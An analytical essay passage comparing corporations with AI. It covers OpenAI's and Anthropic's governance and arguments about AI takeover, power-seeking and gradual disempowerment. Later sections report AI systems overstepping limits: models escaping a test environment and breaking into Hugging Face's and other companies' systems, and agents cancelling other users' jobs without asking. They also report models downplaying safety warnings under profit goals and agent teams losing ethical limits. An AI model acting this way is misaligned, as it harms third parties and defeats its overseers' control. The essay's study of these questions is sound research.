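Musk, who left the board in 2018, sued OpenAI, Altman and its president Greg Brockman in federal court in August 2024. He argued that they had broken a charitable trust by turning the organization he had supported with $38 million into a money-making business. He wanted both men removed and the for-profit company dismantled. Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. OpenAI's lawyer answered that Musk had given the money without conditions and so had no trust to enforce.

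On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, because he had known about the conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The judge adopted the verdict as her own. Fortune (2026) noted that neither she nor the jury ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk called the verdict a calendar technicality and said he would appeal.

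The time limit matters beyond this case. OpenAI moved away from its original form over several years, and each step had a plausible reason. A donor who sues at the first step can show little harm, but one who waits until the change is obvious may be too late. Attorneys general are better placed to watch a slow change, although they have many other charities to supervise. Musk was also an awkward defender of the nonprofit because he had started a competing AI company.

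### The position in December 2026

OpenAI has met many of the conditions on paper. According to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for model releases to be delayed and had met no resistance. In September the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second director without a seat on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published a year after the deal, points out that the nonprofit's other nine directors still sit on both boards.

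The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has staff of its own. Taylor chairs a board whose main power is to overrule the company on safety, but at the trial he described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that staff linked suspicious activity to the test in June and advised that they did not need to stop it. The coalition rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission. The evidence doesn't support a stronger rating, because the duty concerns what directors take into account, and engineers can make a terrible mistake even under directors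 who care only about safety. To prove a breach, an attorney general would need records of the directors' reasoning. OpenAI has not disclosed what the committee knew before the attack, though it says the committee will oversee the investigation.

OpenAI's promise to assist a rival is still on its website, but the new principles it published in April 2026 leave the promise out, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. Altman expected to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he was right about the technology, competitors at a similar level probably had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, which was the trigger OpenAI gave in 2018 for assisting a rival. OpenAI can answer that it expects to get there first, or that no rival is safe enough to deserve help. OpenAI judges both points itself,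 so the promise binds it only if its leaders want it to.

Competition and the cost of computing still push OpenAI to grow. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reported in June that the company had taken the first formal step toward selling shares to the public, at a valuation of $852 billion. One analyst told him that OpenAI had few other ways to raise the capital it needs. Not For Private Gain wants confirmation that the nonprofit's right to choose directors, and the safety committee's contract, will survive the sale.

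### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It has been a public benefit corporation from the start, so it had no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. Its founders instead created a Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Fortune's October 2026 article on Anthropic's filing to go public, the trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. This separates the people who choose most of the directors from those who profit, more cleanly than OpenAI's overlapping boards do.

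Under the filing, the seven co-founders also control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's directors, through a single share held by a company they own. They keep that vote even if they give away their other shares, and each has pledged to give away 80%. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

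This arrangement protects Anthropic from shareholders who want more profit at the expense of its mission. It also leaves outsiders dependent on the judgment of seven founders and a few trustees. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue a benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance profit against its public benefit, but most shareholders have little reason to sue over too much emphasis on profit. No state official has an agreement with Anthropic like the one California has with OpenAI.

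Neither structure solves the problem OpenAI's board faced in November 2023. The board lost, without a shareholder vote, to employees who threatened to leave and an investor ready to hire them. If Anthropic's directors dismissed a popular chief executive or held back a profitable model, its researchers could resign too. The trust has not faced a public conflict of that kind, so its strength is unknown.

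### Whether legal form changes conduct

The limited evidence on benefit corporations does not suggest that the status does much by itself. Ebrahim points out that the board decides how to weigh the various interests and what to report about the company's benefits and harms. J. Haskell Murray found in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) that fewer than one in ten early benefit corporations published the reports their state laws required. Many of those companies were tiny, so ignorance of the law may explain much of the noncompliance.

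Simon Parker and colleagues studied a related status in *The Impact of B Lab Certification on Firm Growth* (2019). B Lab is a private organization that certifies companies for their social and environmental performance. Firms grew more slowly for a short time after certification, especially if they were small or young, possibly because pursuing a purpose takes time and money away from expansion. But B Lab assesses a company before certifying it, whereas a company can become a benefit corporation by changing a few paragraphs of its charter.

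Foundation ownership has a longer record in Denmark, where foundations control some of the country's largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. These foundations have no owners, and a public authority supervises them and must approve changes to their charters. OpenAI's board can give up control of the company without such approval.

Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that Danish companies owned by foundations borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than other companies. Some of this could come from the kinds of founders who leave companies to foundations, or the kinds of companies they leave. Still, one would expect this pattern if foundations have less need to take risks for quick returns. Their caution does not seem to reduce profits, since earlier studies found foundation-owned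 companies about as profitable as investor-owned ones.

Henry Hansmann and Thomsen looked for the reason in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), using data on 113 Danish companies. The companies did better when the foundation's managers were more separate from the company's, for example when the two had different boards. That finding concerns profit rather than a public mission, but the same reasoning applies to OpenAI. Directors who run a company every week find it hard to judge it as outsiders would, and nine of OpenAI's 11 nonprofit directors have to do both.

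Foundation control can be strong in practice. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which holds about three quarters of the company's votes, forced out the company's chairman and its other independent directors, and the foundation's own chairman took over. No staff revolt reversed the decision. But the foundation used its control to make the company compete harder, because Novo Nordisk was losing ground to a competitor in weight-loss drugs.

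## Organizations or individual people as the comparison for AI

The directors of OpenAI and Anthropic have to control a company and, through it, the AI systems it builds. Several writers have treated the two tasks as versions of one problem, since a corporation is also an artificial agent that people created for a purpose and then struggled to control.

### Corporations as slow AI

The science fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk from December 2017. He argued that they all share a hidden goal of bringing in revenue, whatever they sell, because a company without it goes bankrupt or is taken over by a larger one. Stross thought revenue was as vital to them as breathing is to mammals. Companies usually earn it by selling their products, but sometimes they change their surroundings to secure it. His example was the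 car industry, which lobbied for laws that favored cars.

This is close to instrumental convergence, since very different companies end up pursuing the same means. But the comparison with breathing counts against Stross's further claim that companies maximize revenue. A mammal needs enough air and has no use for more, and most of the small-business owners in Hurst and Pugsley's survey seemed to want enough customers and no more.

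According to Boing Boing's (2017) summary, Stross also thought that technology billionaires who feared AI were projecting onto computers their fears of the companies they nominally command. The writer Ted Chiang had made a similar argument in an essay for BuzzFeed, and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in January 2018 in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. Alexander accepted part of the comparison. He wrote that the people who make up Facebook know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and a future AI could be in the same position.

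Alexander rejected the conclusion that the resemblance between companies and AI makes fears of AI absurd. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody infers from this that engineers will never build one. He also thought the story about projection was historically wrong, because Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed the worry before Silicon Valley took it up. Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang's real subject was capitalism. If they were right, Alexander had refuted a claim Chiang cared little about, but it is still true that a resemblance between companies and AI can't show that AI is safe.

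In *Emergences*, the computer scientist Danny Hillis (2019) argued that corporations and nation states already have goals that differ from those of their founders, owners, employees and customers. His main reason was Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he stated as the principle that a controller needs as many possible states as the thing it controls. He concluded that not even Google's founders can control it, because no individual has as many possible states as the company. Hillis suggested that people worried about hypothetical machines should first work out how to control corporations, which ought to be easier, and then apply the lessons to AI.

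Ashby's law, as Hillis stated it, is a problem mainly for someone who wants to control everything a corporation does. For example, the court that got AT&T out of local telephone service could ignore almost everything else about the company.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik replied that people had fared better on average since corporations and modern states appeared, with better health and fewer accidents. She saw no reason in principle for the goals of corporations to conflict with those of individuals. Hillis answered that this depended on the balance of power, which technology might be tipping toward large companies. Gopnik's evidence is a good argument against the view that such conflict is inevitable, but it doesn't show that corporations caused the improvement, and an average can hide disasters such as the famine in Bengal.

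In the same discussion, the political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested that a corporation's goals change with its size. A small restaurant wants to make money and survive, and it doesn't try to influence restaurant regulation, but a huge chain often does because it can. If he is right, the modest behavior of small organizations is weak evidence about what they would do with more power, and the same caution applies to weak AI systems.

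LeCun found the comparison between AI and companies reassuring, since law already shapes what companies pursue and he expected AI to be easier to align. Engineers can retrain an AI system, which legislators cannot do with a company's staff. But Parliament took decades to bring the East India Company under control, and that pace would be far too slow for systems that work much faster than people.

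### Grace's argument from corporations

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used corporations to test the argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. She set out the usual case in three steps:

1. Superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals, because goal-directed systems are useful and because training may produce them by accident.
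2. Their goals will probably lead to a future about as bad as an empty universe. Most goals give an agent a reason to control everything, and nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the goal they intend. A goal such as maximizing a company's revenue can also be useful for a while and deadly later.
3. Such systems could take control from people, either quickly, by inventing powerful technology or improving themselves, or slowly, by gathering resources.

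"Superhuman" here means somewhat more capable than the most capable person. A large corporation meets that standard, since nobody could design and build an airliner alone. Grace therefore repeated the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals because it is profitable. People find it hard to give them safe goals, and a company that maximizes revenue may gain enough influence to harm society openly. Corporations also have more intelligence than any individual, so they should gain power. A couple of parts of the argument don't apply to corporations, such as the role of machine learning, but Grace thought the argument could work without them. Selection among organizations could arguably take the place of training.

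The argument then implies that corporations will very likely ruin the future. Grace agreed that corporations cause real problems, but noted that people and other organized groups keep these under some control and that few consider corporations a threat to human existence. So the original argument must be mistaken or incomplete. Perhaps corporations are safe because they consist of people, who can rein them in, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough to be a threat. In that case, Grace wrote, anyone making the argument about AI has to identify these features and show that AI will differ from corporations in them.

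She thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern but saw no way to become confident that catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely.

The fact that no corporation has caused such a disaster is slightly weaker evidence against the argument than it looks, because nobody would be left to write about a corporation that had killed everyone. But people would have noticed if a corporation had taken permanent control of the world. The argument is also a better fit for Bengal, where a company controlled millions of people's future for a century. The company's success there depended on the state being weak, a condition that isn't part of the general argument.

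Grace gave another reason to doubt the argument, and it fits Cyert and March's department store. A system can push toward a goal in familiar situations without seizing every opportunity to advance it. She imagined an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable. It would plan and forecast like a manager, but it wouldn't invent technology to manipulate everybody's brain, because its designers didn't build it to do that. Customers may prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

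### Whether corporations are the right test

An obvious answer to Grace is that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Even a corporation with two million employees employs only about one in every 4,000 people. Its members want different things, and it spends much of its effort getting them to work together. AI systems don't obviously have such a limit. People will keep building more capable ones because many things they want are hard to achieve, such as curing every disease or winning an election against an opponent who also uses AI. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether a system slightly smarter than the smartest person could take over, because developers will go on to build smarter ones.

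This answer names a relevant difference between corporations and AI, as Grace asked. But it works only if AI will also outgrow the defenses against it, which will improve too and may include other AI systems. For comparison, a modern soldier could defeat many medieval soldiers but cannot seize a country alone. A coup requires trusting other soldiers, who may refuse or inform on the plotters. So the disagreement depends largely on whether many AI systems would act together against people. This is easier to imagine with copies of the same model, which have more in common than soldiers do.

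Companies may also be the wrong organizations to test. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals that could kill a large part of humanity, and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have brought disaster on millions of their own people. Companies have a milder record partly because governments restrain them, and no government would let a company keep nuclear weapons. The record of companies may therefore show how a powerful agent behaves when a stronger one restrains it.

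Governments are closer to the agent in the AI argument, which has no authority above it. Their record is much worse, but it doesn't clearly confirm the argument either, because no government has ruled the whole world and none seems able to last forever.

### Which comparison suits which question

| | People | Organizations | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved drives | Yes | Only through their members | None of their own, but they learn from human writing |
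| Purpose written by others | Only in part, for example by employers | Yes, in a charter or policy | Yes, in instructions and training, though training may instill something else |
| Shaping by selection for results | Evolution, then learning | Growth, failure and imitation | Training rewards results directly, and customers choose among models |
| Dependence on people who can refuse | High for any large project | High, because staff carry out decisions | They need people for chips and electricity, but not for each action |
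| Coordination among parts | One brain | Often poor, because members want different things | Copies can be identical, but teams can still coordinate badly |
| Speed of growth | About 20 years to raise an adult | Usually years or decades | As fast as there is hardware to run more copies |

Organizations are a better comparison for AI than individual people on questions about written purposes. Unlike a person, an organization has goals that its founders wrote and other people have to interpret. The history of OpenAI's mission is a good reason to doubt that a sentence about benefiting humanity will settle what an AI does. List's comparison of group agents with AI is also relevant because it concerns how something can have goals without human feelings.

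Organizations are also a better comparison than individual people for asking whether power-seeking needs evolved drives, provided that an organization's members gain little from its growth. A person's wish for power can't be used to test this, since everyone has evolved drives.

Individual people are probably a better guide than organizations to how a language model will reason, argue and make excuses, because it learned to do these things from people's writing. They are a poor guide to whether it will feel jealousy or resent a rival. Zador and LeCun were right that people tend to assume any clever agent has such feelings.

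Neither organizations nor individual people are a reliable guide to whether outsiders can keep control of an AI system. A dictator depends on soldiers and tax collectors much as a company depends on its staff, but an AI system that can do the work itself may not need people whose support it could lose.

The comparisons fit AI worst on speed of growth. The Methodists grew 7.8% a year, doubling about every nine years, which gave their rivals time to imitate them. The number of copies of an AI model can double when a company opens a new data center.

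### Institutions that need people

Dependence on people limits an organization's power and also affects whom it serves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do so without trying, because institutions can't function without workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A shopper has money to buy coffee mainly because somebody needed her work. States invested in schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

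AI could remove it without any machine wanting power. Firms that replace their staff with cheaper AI systems will take business from firms that don't, including those whose managers would rather employ people. Individuals have less reason to train for work that they expect machines to do, which gives firms more reason to use machines. This is selection among organizations, as with the American churches.

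Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, which some invented numbers can illustrate. American workers receive about 60% of national income, so call the whole economy 100 and their share 60. Suppose AI triples the economy to 300:

- If the workers' share falls to 25%, they receive 75. They are richer than before but have much less influence over what the economy produces. This is relative disempowerment.
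- If it falls to 10%, they receive 30, half of what they had. If prices of land and energy also rise, some of them can't afford necessities. This is absolute disempowerment.

People could avoid the second outcome by owning shares or receiving benefits from the state. But a state that collects its taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what ordinary citizens want.

Organizations have long been reducing their dependence on individuals. In the discussion with Hillis, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that the East India Company relied on clerks who wrote and calculated the same way, so one could replace another. Hillis remarked that an employee could once ignore a policy that was unkind or made no sense, but that this gets harder as companies build their policies into machines. An AI workforce could reduce the dependence on individuals further, because a company could choose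 how often its software refused instructions.

Employees' refusals don't always help the public. If OpenAI's staff had been AIs that couldn't threaten to leave, its nonprofit board might have won its 2023 dispute with Altman.

The claim that institutions serve people because they depend on them also has exceptions. The East India Company depended on Bengal's farmers for taxes, yet it kept collecting taxes from them during the famine. States pay pensions to people who no longer work, although pensioners can vote and many paid for their pensions earlier. Dependence seems to make decent treatment more likely, but it doesn't guarantee it and isn't always necessary for it.

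In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the sociological objection that scenarios like this one leave out people's resistance. In them, every feedback makes the problem worse, and society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks this is implausible because people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. Jedlička adds that the expectation of advanced AI may itself cause great upheaval before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and resist, but they argued that the pressures reinforce each other, since a company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying.

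The history of companies partly supports Jedlička. Merchants, journalists and rival firms all pushed governments to act. But AI would weaken tools such as strikes, so opposition probably has the best chance while workers are still hard to replace. Researchers quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026) say the time to prepare is now.

### What a profit goal does to a model

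Researchers can also test AI systems directly by giving them an organization's goals and watching what changes. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) gave eight models the role of financial assistant at an invented manufacturer. In each trial, a model read a document with an ambiguous warning and a reassurance from a company expert. In one document, workplace accidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that they were still below the reporting threshold.

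Some prompts included a paragraph with an instruction to maximize the company's profitability. The paragraph contained no instruction to play down risks, and it gave equal weight to warnings against raising needless alarms and against missing real ones. Over 3,600 trials, the models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of cases without the paragraph and in 60.5% with it. With the paragraph, they also accepted the expert's reassurance 6.8 percentage points more often and rated the same warnings as less severe.

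The models' written reasoning suggests how this happened. They mentioned the risk in over 99% of trials, with or without the profit paragraph. Without it, 56% of them argued that investigating the problem would be good for profit, for example because an accident costs more than an investigation. With it, only 46% did, and more of them used profit as a reason to do nothing.

A model gets no bonus and has no career to protect, so the result is evidence for the kind of role-based reasoning that could lead an official to pursue an organization's goal without a private stake in it. But follow-up trials with four of the models make it less clear that the goal was responsible. Telling them to maximize growth or efficiency moved their judgments 9.7 points toward accepting reassurance, while a safety goal made no difference. An instruction to use sound business judgment, which names no particular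 goal, moved them 7.2 points, so business language in general may have been enough.

Three of the eight models, from Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, hardly reacted in the main experiment, so the effect isn't inevitable. The warnings were also ambiguous, so a relaxed reading wasn't necessarily wrong. And no model had a chance to gain money or influence. In the experiment, a business instruction weakened another concern, which is one part of dangerous power-seeking but not an example of it.

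In September 2026, Anthropic reported behavior closer to overreach in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. An agent that oversteps like this resembles Russell's coffee robot more than an ambitious official, because its only motive is to complete its task.

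### Models in teams

Some failures of real organizations come from dividing up work. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single models with teams of models on 12 tasks. Ten of the tasks were client requests for business proposals, modeled on cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 models did better on business goals than single models but scored 2.92 points lower on a 1-to-7 ethics scale.

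Part of the gap came from refusals. A single model sometimes declined to write the proposal, but when an agent in a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and shared the work among themselves, so the refusal changed little. Most of the gap had another cause, since it was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues left out every refusal. They suggest that agents working on narrow parts of a problem lost sight of ethical limits on the whole.

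Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause more closely. In one of their tasks, a manager agent and eight coding agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Both goals together were impossible. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, which already brought the average to

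(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between lives and money. The share of sepsis cases caught by teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about 59 percentage points lower than the share the model caught working alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and close to zero for the two least capable models. In a second task, where the agents built a program to recommend news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, about 3 points. So a model's capability is a poor guide to how safely its teams will behave.

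The main cause of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to fix a problem when they found one. Once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for testing, discovery and repair, most of the gap disappeared. The evidence was weaker in the news task, where the same habits appeared but explained less of the gap.

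It is usually good for an AI agent to keep to its assigned task, since an agent that exceeds its instructions can do harm. But if every agent does this, there may be nobody responsible for whether the whole program is safe. Merton's officials failed in a similar way by following the rules too closely, partly because of pride, pensions and promotion. The agents had no such private motives, so divided work can cause these failures without them.

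Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the authority to change any agent's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. With both in place, the teams generally went back to behaving roughly like a single agent. The experiment covered only Claude models.

The agents in these experiments shared a goal. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent served a different user, which is closer to Cyert and March's view of a company as a coalition. In one of the paper's four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent serving all the researchers achieved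 64%. Large teams often stalled. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba took resources by canceling or shrinking other users' jobs without asking, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did it. This was the closest the experiments came to power-seeking, though on a tiny scale. Runs with these takeovers usually had a better total result than runs of the same scenario without them, so the agents may have been taking capacity that would otherwise have gone to less valuable work. The users who lost capacity would probably still have objected.

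Adding a leader to the Claude teams helped at every team size. When the researchers also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams with four or eight users did better than the single agent.

Copies of one model can also coordinate badly because they are so similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. Agents running OpenAI's Sol model completed an average of 6.00 jobs when they all saw the same information, 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, and 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The proportion of agents choosing each option was nearly the same in the two conditions with numbers, so the improvement came from how the choices were spread among the groups.

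This evidence only somewhat weakens the worry that AI systems will automatically act together. Colluding against people differs from coordinating over a budget because it would also require secrecy. The remedies were also easy to apply. An operator can give new instructions to a thousand agents at once, whereas a company can't make its staff agree by adding a sentence to their instructions. If corporations have been safe because they coordinate poorly, poor coordination may not protect people from AI for long.

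### What models learn from people

None of these systems is a clean test of whether power-seeking needs evolved drives, because language models learn from writing by humans, who have those drives. An agent that cancels a colleague's job may have worked out that its user will benefit, or it may be imitating how people behave in stories and office emails. So's models may have played down accidents because many managers described in their training data did.

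Training on human writing can't fully explain how AI models behave. Models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Anthropic all learned from it, yet some took over other users' jobs several times per run and Opus 5 never did. The companies' later training probably accounts for much of the difference. That training rewards models for finishing tasks and for following rules, and the balance varies by company.

A program that learns a game only by playing against itself would be a cleaner test, because it has no human behavior to imitate. Such programs have learned to value extra pieces in chess, which help with almost any plan for winning. This supports the weakest of the claims Thorstad distinguished, that some means are useful for many ends. It provides little evidence about the stronger claims, because a chess program never has to weigh winning against anything else people care about.
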